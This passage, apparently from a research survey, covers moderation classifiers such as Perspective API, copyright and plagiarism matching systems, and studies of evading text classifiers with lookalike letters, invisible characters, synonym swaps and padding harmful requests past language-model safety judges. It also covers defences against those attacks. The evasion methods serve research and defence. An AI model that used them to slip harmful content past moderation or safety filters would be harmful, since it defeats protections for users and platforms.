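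Sites kept some independence because they chose their own attributes and thresholds, and decided whether a high score led to a warning, a place in a moderator's queue or a ban. A newspaper whose moderators read the flagged comments could catch false alarms that would have led to bans under an automatic system.

Using many different classifiers can make moderation inconsistent across sites. Yphtach Lelkes and Neil Fasching compared several AI moderation systems, and in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes criticizes companies for deciding what people may say without a consistent standard. With one shared classifier, sites are consistent, but the company that runs it has great influence over what counts as acceptable.

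Research depended on Perspective even more. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 18 critiqued it, 83 tested it or compared it with other systems, 50 used it to measure online discussions, 29 to filter training data for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models or the text they generated. In the last three groups, any error in Perspective could cause an error in the findings. For example, before Nogara and colleagues discovered the bias against German, one study had reported that German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory were more toxic than English ones.

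Using Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model is riskier still. If the filter wrongly removes harmless text in African-American English, the model learns less about that dialect. If Perspective then scores the model's output, avoiding the dialect improves the model's toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that this cycle hides and reinforces errors. They didn't measure the size of the effect, but they cite other research which found that such filtering disproportionately removes minority dialects and topics.

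Perspective may look worse than its rivals because Jigsaw published so much about it. Jigsaw released datasets, model descriptions and tests of Perspective's biases, and it let outsiders test the system for free. Outsiders cannot examine most companies' internal moderation systems in the same way.

Rieder and Skop asked in 2021 what would happen if Google stopped the project. Jigsaw later announced in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it was closing Perspective API, explaining that advances in AI had reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind and that it wanted to work on new challenges. Jigsaw accepted new requests for access until February 2026 and isn't helping users move to another service.

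Sites can switch to other classifiers, including language models prompted with a site's own rules. But a threshold of 0.7 on Perspective has no equivalent on another system, so each site has to choose new thresholds, preferably by testing them on its own comments. Switching doesn't always remove Perspective's influence. Detoxify, the most popular open-source alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and its developers warn that it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the writer meant.

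Researchers won't be able to repeat old measurements once Perspective closes. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the labelling instructions. Unless Jigsaw does so, researchers will be able to compare a new classifier with Perspective only on texts it has already scored.

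## Copyright: matching against known works

The best-known systems for finding copied text still compare strings of words or characters with a database of known works. Neural networks help mainly with reworded copies.

A copyright system has to identify the work a text came from, whereas Perspective could score a comment from its words alone. A classifier with one label for every known work would need millions of labels. Its developers would also have to retrain it for each new work, while a database would only need a new entry.

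Even when a match is correct, a program that receives only the text can't tell whether the copy is lawful. The same chapter of a novel may appear with permission on the publisher's website and without it on a pirate site.

Much of the matching technology comes from plagiarism checking. Plagiarism and copyright infringement overlap, but either can occur without the other. A website that reprints a whole article under the original author's name may be infringing copyright, although it isn't plagiarising. Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, so a student who takes only an idea without credit may be plagiarising without infringing copyright.

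### Hashes, word sequences and MinHash

The simplest method is exact hashing, which looks up a text's hash among those of known works. It almost never gives a false match, but one extra space changes the hash, so it finds only exact copies.

To find partial copies, programs cut each text into overlapping sequences of words. Take these two ten-word sentences:

- The committee will publish its final report on Monday morning.
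- The committee will publish the final report on Monday morning.

Each sentence contains eight three-word sequences, from "the committee will" to "on Monday morning". The changed word is in three of them, so the sentences share the other five. Together they have 8 + 8 − 5 = 11 distinct sequences. The usual measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared sequences by the number of distinct ones, which gives 5/11, or about 0.45.

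Changing one word in ten more than halves the similarity. Changing the third, sixth and ninth words would leave seven of the ten words the same but reduce the similarity to zero, because every three-word sequence would include a changed word. Shorter sequences still match after more editing, but they also match by chance more often.

Comparing all the sequences in one document with those in millions of others would take too long. MinHash reduces each document to a short list of numbers:

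1. A hash function gives every sequence a number that is effectively random but is the same wherever the sequence occurs.
2. The program keeps only the smallest number in each document.
3. It repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, so each document ends up with 100 numbers.
4. The share of positions at which two documents have the same number is an estimate of their Jaccard similarity.

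This works because each of the 11 sequences in the example is equally likely to get the smallest number. If that number belongs to one of the five shared sequences, both sentences keep it. Otherwise, the sentences keep different numbers. The chance that they agree is therefore 5/11, which equals their similarity. With 100 hash functions, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05.

The program can also skip most comparisons. Suppose it divides the 100 numbers into 20 groups of five and compares two documents only if they agree on at least one whole group. For documents with similarity s, this happens with probability

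1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰.

That is 99.96% at a similarity of 0.8, about 32% for the two sentences above, and 0.02% at 0.1.

Jaccard similarity is a poor measure for excerpts. If someone pastes a 300-word poem into a 10,000-word essay, their similarity is only about 0.03. Systems that search for excerpts therefore store a fingerprint of each phrase and look the phrases up one by one.

### Plagiarism checkers and CopyPatrol

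Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker used by many universities, compares documents with known works. According to Hanson, in *How to bring deeper meaning to the Similarity Score*, it splits a document into phrases, drops common words such as "and", and gives each phrase a fingerprint. It then looks for the same fingerprints in databases of 1.2 billion student papers, 70 billion web pages and 180 million articles. A document can have up to 80,000 phrases, and the databases contain about 7 trillion.

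Once Turnitin has found possible matches, it uses natural language processing and strict rules to remove false ones. It also looks for hidden text and replaced characters. The language processing may involve a neural network, but Hanson doesn't say.

Turnitin's *Overview of the Similarity Report* defines the similarity score as the number of matching words divided by the total number of words. A 2,000-word essay with 500 matching words scores 25%, whether the student plagiarized those words or quoted them properly. Teachers can exclude quotations and bibliographies from the calculation, but they still have to read the matches.

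Turnitin also has an AI-writing detector, which its *AI writing detection* (2023) describes as separate from the similarity score. According to *AI Paraphrasing Detection in Turnitin* (2026), the detector divides a submission into overlapping segments of about 5 to 10 sentences and scores each sentence from 0 for human to 1 for AI. If it marks text as AI-generated, a second model looks for signs of paraphrasing software. Both models are text classifiers, most likely neural ones, but they can't identify a source, so an essay copied from an old book could pass the AI check.

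Wikipedia's volunteers use a tool called CopyPatrol to find text that editors have copied from elsewhere. It sends edits to iThenticate, another Turnitin product, which compares them with 54 billion web pages and with publishers' content, according to Turnitin's *Supporting Wikipedia’s content integrity at scale*. People edit Wikipedia almost half a million times a day, so volunteers couldn't search for the source of every addition. An earlier bot flagged edits for volunteers to review if their similarity to another text was above 50%, according to Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/EranBot 3*.

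Many of the matches are innocent because other websites republish Wikipedia's articles, as its licence allows. An editor's text can therefore match a page that copied it from Wikipedia. iThenticate lets Wikipedia exclude known mirror sites, and volunteers make the final decision on the remaining matches. Turnitin mentions no neural network in its account of this process. It also gives no error rates to support its marketing claim that nothing goes undetected.

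### Matching by meaning

Someone who copies a text but rewrites every sentence can evade these methods. "The panel's concluding findings come out early on Monday" means much the same as the first example sentence but shares no three-word sequence with it.

A neural system compares embeddings, the lists of numbers introduced earlier, instead of the words themselves. It splits both documents into sentences or paragraphs and uses an encoder to turn each one into an embedding. For two embeddings a and b, it then computes the cosine similarity,

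a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The system reports pairs above a threshold.

Developers train the encoder much as Google trained RETVec, but with pairs of texts that have the same meaning instead of different spellings of a word. If the pairs include sentences and their translations, the encoder learns to place a French translation near its English original, and the system can match the two without translating either. This matters for copyright because publishing a translation usually requires permission.

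The main drawback of matching by meaning is false matches, because independently written texts often say similar things. Two reporters who cover the same announcement will write sentences with similar meanings even if neither has seen the other's story. Texts seldom share long runs of identical words by chance.

The number of false matches grows with the size of the database. Suppose an embedding system wrongly matches a passage with one in a million unrelated articles. If it searched 180 million articles, the number in Turnitin's databases, it would return about 180 false matches for that passage. A stricter threshold would remove many of them, but it would also miss more of the heavily reworded copies the system is meant to find.

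### The PAN tasks on plagiarism by language models

PAN is a series of research competitions on text analysis. Its organisers revived their plagiarism task in 2025, after a ten-year break, to test how well software can detect text that language models have reworded.

Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) built the test described in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* by pairing scientific papers on similar subjects and replacing some paragraphs in one paper with paraphrases of paragraphs from the other. Three language models wrote the paraphrases. The final dataset had 78,038 pairs, about 30% of them without plagiarism. In most of the pairs without plagiarism, a language model had reworded some of the paper's own paragraphs, so a system that only looked for AI writing would wrongly flag them as plagiarism.

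The systems had to find each copied paragraph and its source. The table gives results for four of the organisers' own systems and the best entry from a competing team. Each case of plagiarism counts equally. The last two columns give results on PAN's 2012 data, which predates large language models.

| Method | Recall, 2025 | Precision, 2025 | Recall, 2012 data | Precision, 2012 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
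| Matching word sequences | 5% | 54% | 24% | 93% |
| Linq, an embedding model for search | 83% | 45% | 42% | 44% |
| Qwen2 embeddings | 54% | 18% | 38% | 2% |
| Llama embeddings | 40% | 14% | 19% | 2% |
| Averaged word embeddings (team yukino) | 46% | 45% | – | – |

Matching word sequences was almost useless against the paraphrases. Linq found most of them, but more than half of its matches were wrong. On the 2012 data, matching word sequences was far more precise than any of the embeddings. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the embedding systems, because they worked on whole paragraphs and much of the plagiarism in that data was in shorter passages.

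Llama's embeddings were about twice as likely to flag an innocent reworded paragraph as a plagiarised one. The organisers suspect this was because they chose pairs of papers on closely related subjects, so even unplagiarised paragraphs looked alike. Real collections contain many unrelated papers, which are easier to tell apart, but they also contain much less plagiarism. Precision in actual use could therefore be higher or lower than in the test.

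Most systems found fewer copies when the prompt called for heavier rewriting. The simplest prompt had the model paraphrase a paragraph for a professional audience. The hardest had it rephrase the paragraph completely, and included the preceding paragraph so that the new text would fit in.

The 2026 task was closer to what a journal faces, because it didn't specify which papers to compare. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, had four language models write fake papers, each merging two to four real ones. Competitors had to find the sources among 100,000 papers. The main test had 200 fakes, which the organisers had filtered for quality. A second test had 543 unfiltered fakes, each written by one model from three sources in a single step.

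The organisers' word-based method was BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by how many of the query's words they contain, giving more weight to rare words. The table shows the share of true sources that each method put in its top ten. For the main test, the table also gives the official score, nDCG, which is 1 when all the sources are at the top in the right order.

| Method | Official score, main test | Sources found, main test | Sources found, unfiltered test |
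|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on whole documents | 0.553 | 57.7% | 55.0% |
| Linq embeddings | 0.391 | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| BM25 on separate paragraphs (FosuAI) | 0.626 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| E5 embeddings (ENGsTF) | 0.385 | 43.3% | 53.4% |
| E5 embeddings with BM25 (ENGsTF) | 0.585 | 61.2% | 77.4% |
| BM25 with GTE embeddings (JLP, the winner) | 0.799 | 85.4% | – |

In the main test, counting words worked better than Linq, the embedding model that had done best the year before. The organisers think this is because paraphrasing leaves technical terms unchanged. A language model that rewrites every sentence of a physics paper still has to name the same particle. Most of the sources were in physics or computer science, so the result may not apply to novels, which have fewer such terms apart from the characters' names.

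The filtering probably helped BM25 too. Two language models had scored the fakes partly on how many searchable clues each one gave to its sources, and a third used those scores to help choose the final 200. In a test without the filter, BM25 and Linq performed almost equally well, and Linq found slightly more of the sources when the organisers counted the top 100 results instead of the top ten. That test also differed in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole change.

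The winning team, JLP, searched for each sentence separately with both methods and combined the rankings. It had made 200 practice fakes to tune the system, and found that searching by single sentences worked better than by longer passages. Each sentence usually comes from one source, even when the whole document mixes several. The team didn't submit its code, so the organisers couldn't run its system on the unfiltered fakes.

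No system found a source for one of the 200 fakes, a paper about digital health tools. Its actual sources were about turning stories into videos and about image recognition, and the organisers concluded that the language model had made it up. They also asked whether some of the unfiltered fakes still contained enough of their sources to count as plagiarism. Copyright infringement is even more doubtful, because a paper that keeps only another paper's ideas may not infringe.

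### Content ID

YouTube's Content ID does the same for audio and video, on a much larger scale. Rightsholders supply reference files, and YouTube turns them into fingerprints and scans uploads for matches. When it finds one, it automatically makes a claim on the rightsholder's behalf. YouTube doesn't say how much of the matching relies on neural networks.

YouTube's Content ID handled 2,502,941,368 copyright claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to Van der Sar's TorrentFreak article *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* (2026). All of the claims came from 4,454 rightsholders. In over 90% of cases, the rightsholder chose to leave the video online and earn money from it.

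Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes, which is about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. Like other appeal figures, this isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate, since many wrong claims may go undisputed. Uploaders also win if the rightsholder doesn't respond in time, so some of the claims they defeated may have been correct. Uploaders who appealed after a rightsholder rejected their dispute won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the point where the rightsholder had to sue or give up, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

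In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.97% of the claims that rightsholders made by hand and 0.42% of the automatic ones. The automatic claims may well be more accurate, but rightsholders make manual claims on videos that the system missed, which are probably harder cases.

For *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested Content ID by privately uploading several thousand videos, and judged its technology to be advanced. But an accurate match still credits the wrong person if somebody has registered a recording that belongs to someone else. YouTube limits access to Content ID partly for this reason. Anyone can use its public takedown form, where its reviewers considered more than 6% of removal requests in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership.

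Some uploaders alter videos to avoid a match, and YouTube says its system has to recognise these copies without catching works that are merely similar. Researchers have found that altered copies can evade such matching systems.

### Filters on AI-written code

AI services can reproduce protected text from their training data, and some check for this before showing users an answer. In 2022, the code-hosting service GitHub gave users of Copilot, its AI programming assistant, the option to block any suggestion that matched at least 150 characters (about three or four lines) of public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022).

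Users can now choose to see matching code instead of blocking it. GitHub then shows them where the code appears and any licence it has detected, but they have to decide whether the licence permits their intended use. GitHub also offers this service to other AI tools.

Copilot writes its suggestions with a neural network, but its filter for matching code searches an index. According to GitHub's current documentation, the index covers all public code on GitHub, and the filter compares it with each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code. Fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match. Some matches are probably routine code that many programmers would write the same way, so the figure doesn't show how often Copilot copies code protected by copyright.

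Microsoft, which owns GitHub, says the filter helps keep out suggestions that "closely match" public code. If spacing is the only difference that the filter ignores, renaming one variable could hide a copied passage. GitHub also updates the index only every few months and leaves out private projects and code hosted elsewhere, so Copilot could reproduce code from another website without triggering the filter.

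## Experiments on deliberately altered text

Researchers deliberately alter texts and count how often a classifier's label changes. This tests for a weakness similar to that of matching systems, which can miss a copied passage after a small edit.

### The definition and the measures

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, give the usual definition. Let f be the classifier, x a text and y its correct label. An altered text x′ is a successful attack if

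f(x) = y, f(x′) ≠ y and x′ ~ x,

where ~ means that people read the two texts the same way. The first condition is there because a spammer whose message already gets through has no reason to change it.

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, use four main measures:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier gets right.
- Accuracy under attack is the share it still gets right after an attack program has tried to alter each text.
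- The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the program found an alteration that changed the label.
- The number of queries is how often, on average, the program had to run the classifier to succeed.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the embedding model BGE-M3 to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. It labelled 93.36% correctly, but only 6.59% after a program called TextFooler replaced words with near-synonyms. TextFooler's success rate was therefore 1 − 6.59/93.36, or 92.94%. It needed about 91 queries per sentence, which is easy for someone with a copy of the model. Testing messages on a live platform would take a person far longer and might be detected.

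These measures record the worst result of a search, whereas random typos measure something milder. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, write robustness as the average over all texts of

min over x′ in A(x) of 1[f(x′) = y],

where A(x) is the set of permitted alterations and 1[…] is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. If one alteration in a thousand changes the label, the text scores 0. Programs can rarely try every combination of edits, so they usually overestimate robustness.

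Chai and colleagues also take the minimum over kinds of attack, because an attacker who finds a filter's weak spot will keep using it.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *perturber* (2026), which describes a shared library of 68 alterations, points out that researchers usually write their own versions of each alteration and that small differences between these versions change the results.

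### Why people have to check the meaning

A program can test the first two conditions but not the third, so it uses substitutes such as a limit on the number of changed words. These substitutes are unreliable. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites research on image generators in which a one-character change turned a word into a different word and made the generator draw a different object. Some researchers therefore forbid any edit that turns a word into another English word.

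The examples in Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019), *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, show what happens when no person checks the altered texts. Their program inserted "Yukos", the name of a Russian oil company, before "bloody nose" in a basketball report, and the network relabelled the report from sports to world news. In a complaint about a shop that had sent a "completely different movie", the program deleted "completely" and changed "different" to "trivia", and the network then labelled the complaint as good. Both count as successes in the statistics. A reader would be puzzled by the altered basketball report but still recognise it, whereas they might not work out what a "trivia movie" was.

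Success rates overstate how many alterations preserve the meaning if no one has checked the altered texts. They may overstate the danger by less, because a spam message can be imperfectly written and still get people to follow the link.

An alteration also has to survive delivery. For *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered texts between real phones. Invisible characters and lookalike letters arrived intact. A third alteration, which had worked in other researchers' laboratory tests, didn't survive the sending app, so the team excluded it from its assessment of real threats.

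### Why classifiers fail

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues sort alterations by whether they change characters, words, whole sentences or a mixture, and attackers by whether they know a model's internal workings or see only its outputs. Salman and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the outputs, while Chai and colleagues assume one who knows the internal workings, on the principle that a secure system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works.

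The tokenizer is one cause of failure, as with the disguised words in spam. Pruthi and colleagues found that when an attacker could search for damaging misspellings, models that read word pieces or characters coped worse than models that look up whole words, even though part of a misspelt word is still intact. A whole-word model gives nearly every misspelling the same "unknown" code, so the attacker has few different inputs to try. Each edit gives a word-piece or character model a different input, and one of them may cause an error. With two well-chosen character edits per sentence, they could reduce every type of model they tested to the level of guessing.

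Classifiers also learn to rely on individual words as shortcuts. Soll and colleagues' program drew partly on words that occurred in only one class of the training data, which made them strong evidence for that class. This is why "Yukos" could outweigh the rest of a basketball report. The same reliance on individual words explains many of Perspective's errors on HateCheck, where a few words reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase.

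Training texts usually come from people who weren't trying to avoid the classifier, and developers choose the model that does best on more texts of the same kind. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, show how this can mislead. They trained a Polish safety classifier in three ways and tested each version on familiar texts and on 520 harmful requests written in an unfamiliar style. The F1 scores, averaged over five categories, were 0.911, 0.914 and 0.914 on the familiar texts, but 0.70, 0.66 and 0.61 on the unfamiliar ones. The version that scored lowest on the familiar texts therefore scored highest on the unfamiliar ones. The differences on familiar texts are too small to be a good basis for choosing a model.

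### Word counts, encoders and language models compared

Replacing word-count filters with neural classifiers would have made moderation easier to evade if the neural classifiers were more fragile. In one of the more direct tests of this, Salman and colleagues trained seven classifiers on the same text messages and tested them on a few hundred spam messages before and after alteration. The visible changes affected only words from a list of 500 common spam keywords, and each keyword either had at most one character changed or was replaced with a similar word. The table gives the percentage of spam that each classifier caught. The third column averages the results for six kinds of visible change.

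| Classifier | Unaltered | Visible changes | Invisible characters | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on word counts | 76.8 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Random forest on word counts | 61.7 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| LightGBM on word counts | 62.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| fastText | 96.9 | 72.5 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| Convolutional network | 85.5 | 40.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| LSTM | 93.9 | 70.7 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
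| BERT | 99.0 | 96.0 | 94.9 | 41.3 |

The three word-count classifiers (random forests and LightGBM combine many decision trees) did worst on every alteration. Each also scored exactly the same on invisible characters as on lookalike letters, as would be expected if both changes turned the keywords into unknown words and left the classifier with only the rest of the message.

BERT's results show how strongly text preparation affects spam detection. Invisible characters barely affected BERT, probably because its standard tokenizer deletes them first. The tokenizer doesn't convert lookalike letters, and BERT missed more than half of the spam containing them. A publicly available spam model based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with a different tokenizer, caught only 17.6% of messages with invisible characters.

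The test puts classifiers based on word counts at a disadvantage because it alters the words they rely on most. Other comparisons are closer. Górski and colleagues trained a logistic regression that counted short runs of characters as well as words. On the unfamiliar requests it scored 0.462, against 0.496 for their encoder at a threshold suitable for real use. On familiar texts the scores were 0.868 and 0.911, so the encoder's advantage was no larger on the unfamiliar ones.

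*Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) compares a fine-tuned encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, with a detector based on linguistic features at identifying AI-written Korean essays. The encoder was more accurate on clean essays, but its accuracy fell almost to chance once the typo rate passed 3%. The feature-based detector declined slowly and was more accurate from a typo rate of about 4%. However, this task is unusual because typos are a plausible sign of a human writer, whereas they don't make a spam message look honest in the same way. The researchers added typos only to the AI-written essays, so the alteration added misleading evidence as well as hiding words.

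Classifiers based on word counts are much more fragile than neural ones on misspelt spam, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that neural classifiers are more fragile. The form in which a model receives text and the data it was trained on seem to matter more than whether it is a neural network.

Large language models handle some alterations very well. In 2002, padding spam with innocent words could get it past Paul Graham's filter. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) describes a modern test of this tactic, which buried harmful requests in 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text. Across six systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the padding succeeded at most 5% of the time.

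In *Harder to Defend* (2026), detectors built on GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 still missed roughly two-thirds of a set of rewritten toxic Chinese texts, mostly because the rewriting made the hostility indirect and less because it changed characters. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tests 12 language models on Chinese text with altered characters and distinguishes three kinds of error: misreading the characters, failing to recover the intended words and misjudging those words. Better spelling correction would help only with the first two.

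Larger models seem to handle altered text better, but the evidence is hard to interpret. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.694 for a Polish safety encoder with 443 million weights and 0.638 for one with 124 million, on texts with 15 kinds of alteration. The larger model may score higher only because it is better on all texts, altered or not. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (2023), GPT-2 kept more of its accuracy under alteration than T5 or BERT, but on several tasks it was less accurate than they were on unaltered text, so it had less accuracy to lose.

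Wang and Lin left language models out of their benchmark after Llama 3 and Phi-3, both from 2024, did worse than encoders on unaltered text. None of these studies tests word-count classifiers, encoders and current language models on the same altered texts, so it is uncertain how language models rank against the other two.

### Correcting the text before classifying it

The simplest defence is to correct the altered text before classifying it. Pruthi and colleagues did this with a small recurrent network that predicts the intended words. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. For other misspellings, the network also uses the surrounding words.

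In 2019 experiments, a word-recognition network protected a classifier against altered text better than training on altered examples did. One well-chosen character edit cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the network raised it to 75%. When the attacker could only swap neighbouring letters, the network raised accuracy to 88.3%.

Spelling correction can introduce new errors. On heavily misspelt reviews, the network got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 11.2% for a free spellchecker. The most accurate corrector didn't always protect the classifier best, because an attacker benefits from a corrector that can produce many different outputs. *SWE2* (2024) also found that spelling correction helped an older hate-speech classifier, though not consistently.

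Górski and colleagues used fixed rules instead of a network to undo alterations. Their program, which needs no training, converts lookalike letters to ordinary ones, closes up spaced-out words, removes repeated characters and replaces digits that stand in for letters, while leaving links and real numbers unchanged. Six alterations had lowered the classifier's average F1 from 0.496 to 0.405, and the rules raised it to 0.473. The share of predictions changed by the alterations fell from 8.7% to 3.0%, and to zero for lookalike letters.

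The team acknowledges that its rules reverse alterations it had made itself, three of which the classifier had also seen in training, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would work against someone who adapts to them. All 520 requests were harmful, so the experiment also couldn't show whether the rules cause false alarms. A rule that converts Cyrillic letters to Latin ones is safe on a Polish site but would garble a Russian comment. Google's RETVec avoids fixed rules by learning which spellings belong together.

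### Training on altered examples

In adversarial training, developers alter some of the training texts, keep the correct labels and train the classifier on both versions. Salman and colleagues used this method to retrain BERT, altering 10% of the spam in their training set. The retrained model caught 99.5% of messages with lookalike letters, up from 41.3%.

However, the false positive rate rose from 0.30% to 0.82%, or from 15 to 41 of the 5,000 legitimate test messages. If 5% of messages are spam, precision drops from about 95% to 86%. That may be too many false positives for a filter that handles bank alerts and login codes.

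The protection also works mainly against alterations similar to those in the training data. When Salman and colleagues trained BERT on only inserted letters and invisible characters, it came within 2.3 points of the fully trained version on five other kinds of visible change. On lookalike letters, it caught 79.7%, almost 20 points fewer. Once developers know about lookalikes, they can close that gap by adding them to the training data.

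The gains were much smaller in older work. Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy from 64.1% to only 69.2% when an attacker could swap two letters anywhere in a sentence. Their attacker searched for the most damaging swap, which probably explains much of the difference.

A faster variant shifts the embeddings slightly during training instead of altering the words. Wang and Lin tested three such methods. The slowest, PGD, made training take 4 to 10 times as long but raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.59% to 8.73% on the film-review sentences. A common explanation for the small gain is that most of the shifted embeddings don't correspond to any real word.

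Salman and colleagues also combined classifiers, since an alteration that defeats one tokenizer may not defeat another. Flagging a message if any one of fastText, the LSTM or BERT flagged it caught 83.4% of spam with lookalike letters. Requiring two of the three to agree caught 45.4%, and requiring all three caught 18.4%. But the single-vote rule also flags any legitimate message that even one classifier wrongly flags. The LSTM alone wrongly flags 2.90% of legitimate messages, so the combined rate must be between 2.90% and 3.54%, around ten times BERT's. At a spam prevalence of 5%, precision would be about 60–64%.

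### Defensive distillation and temperature

Defensive distillation came from image recognition. It uses a temperature T, which softens a network's scores. If the network's raw output for class i is lᵢ, the class's probability is

yᵢ = e^(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(lⱼ/T).

If a network's raw outputs for two classes are 4 and 0, the first class has a probability of 98% at a temperature of 1 but 55% at a temperature of 20. Developers train one network as usual, compute soft scores for the training data at a high temperature, and train a second network of the same size on those scores. They then set the temperature back to 1. This is meant to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

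Soll and colleagues tested distillation on text in 2019, using a convolutional network and two datasets, news stories and film reviews, at four temperatures. Distillation barely changed the attack's success rate, which was 98% without it and 96–98% with it. The average number of changes needed rose slightly, from 3.5 to about 4.2 for news stories, and the typical successful attack still needed only one. Accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 88.5% to between 78.0% and 82.5% with distillation.

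They suggest that distillation mainly hides the gradient, which an attacker can use to work out how the output responds to small changes. An attack on an image adds the gradient to the pixels, but their program used it only to rank words by importance, and a rough ranking was enough. Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2016 that a slightly modified attack could defeat defensive distillation on images.

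A related method has done much better in recent tests. Wang and Lin trained encoders at a temperature of about 10, without a second network. On the film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks rose from 6.59% to 43.27%, and DeBERTa's from 8.57% to 56.07%. Training took about 10% longer, and accuracy on unaltered text barely changed.

This result needs a further check. An attack program uses changes in the scores to choose its alterations, so it searches poorly when the scores barely change, even if a damaging alteration exists. Wang and Lin cite earlier research by Raina and colleagues, who called this effect an illusion of robustness and proposed high-temperature training to achieve real robustness. But Wang and Lin describe running the attack programs at their default settings. Recalibrating the scores before the attack would better show how much of the gain is real.

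### Detecting and repairing altered texts

Other defences try to recognise an altered text and repair it. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation*, use two different networks trained for the same task. The simplest test would be whether they disagree, but between 20% and 55% of the texts altered to mislead one network also misled the other. The team therefore compared their probabilities as well. If the networks give class i the probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the difference is

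D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

In one example, both networks labelled an altered positive review as negative, one with 97% confidence and the other with 68%. That gives a difference of 0.26, above the threshold of 0.11, so the system treated the review as suspicious.

It then makes many slightly different versions of a suspicious text, by substituting synonyms or by translating it into another language and back. It classifies the versions until one label has a statistically convincing majority, and outputs a version with that label. This repaired about 80% of the altered texts. The fastest way of making versions took about a second per text. A service with Perspective's former traffic of 5,800 requests a second would need thousands of processors to do that for every comment, so it would have to choose which comments to process. Two networks will also give different labels to some unaltered but ambiguous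 texts, and processing those takes time too.

Chai and colleagues had the language model Llama rephrase each incoming text several times, ran a classifier on the original and the rephrased versions, and averaged the scores. Rephrasing should help because an alteration tuned to one exact wording probably won't fool the classifier once the wording changes. They chose Llama because many other models refuse to rephrase harmful text.

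They compared this defence with others on tweets from PHEME, a dataset of rumours about news events. Four attack programs altered the tweets. One changed characters, one changed words, one changed sentences, and one made changes at several levels. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates against each defence across the four programs, averaged over 20 runs. All the defences protect BERT except those marked as using five encoders.

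| Defence | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| Training on altered examples | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| Random synonym replacement (SAFER) | 45.4 | 61.4 |
| Detecting and restoring altered words | 30.2 | 41.2 |
| Cleaning the text with a language model | 19.4 | 34.5 |
| Averaging over rephrased versions | 16.0 | 31.9 |
| Five encoders with adversarial training | 21.4 | 27.0 |
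| Five encoders, averaging over rephrased versions | 12.1 | 19.7 |

Changing the input worked better than changing BERT's training. Even the best defence failed on almost a fifth of the texts altered by the most successful program, and these general-purpose programs weren't designed to beat a filter that rephrases its input. Running a language model on every post also loses much of the cost advantage of a small encoder. A platform could save money by rephrasing only posts with scores near its threshold, but it would then miss altered posts with scores far below the threshold.

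### Certified guarantees

Only test results support the defences described so far. A certified defence comes with a proof that no alteration of a specified kind and size can change the label.

One way to get such a proof is to classify random fragments. Suppose a message has 20 words. The filter picks 4 at random, hides the rest and classifies what is left. It repeats this, say, 1,000 times and takes the majority label. If an attacker replaces one word, only 4/20 of the possible fragments contain it, so at most 20% of the votes can change. In general, if the attacker replaces d of n words and each fragment keeps k, the share of fragments with at least one replaced word is

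1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For two replaced words that is 37%, and for three it is 51%.

If the filter would classify 95% of all possible fragments of the message as spam, replacing any two words leaves at least 58% classified as spam, which is still a majority, so the label can't change. Three replacements could reduce the share to 44%, so the guarantee covers only two. Because the filter classifies only a sample of the fragments, it uses a cautious lower estimate in place of the 95%.

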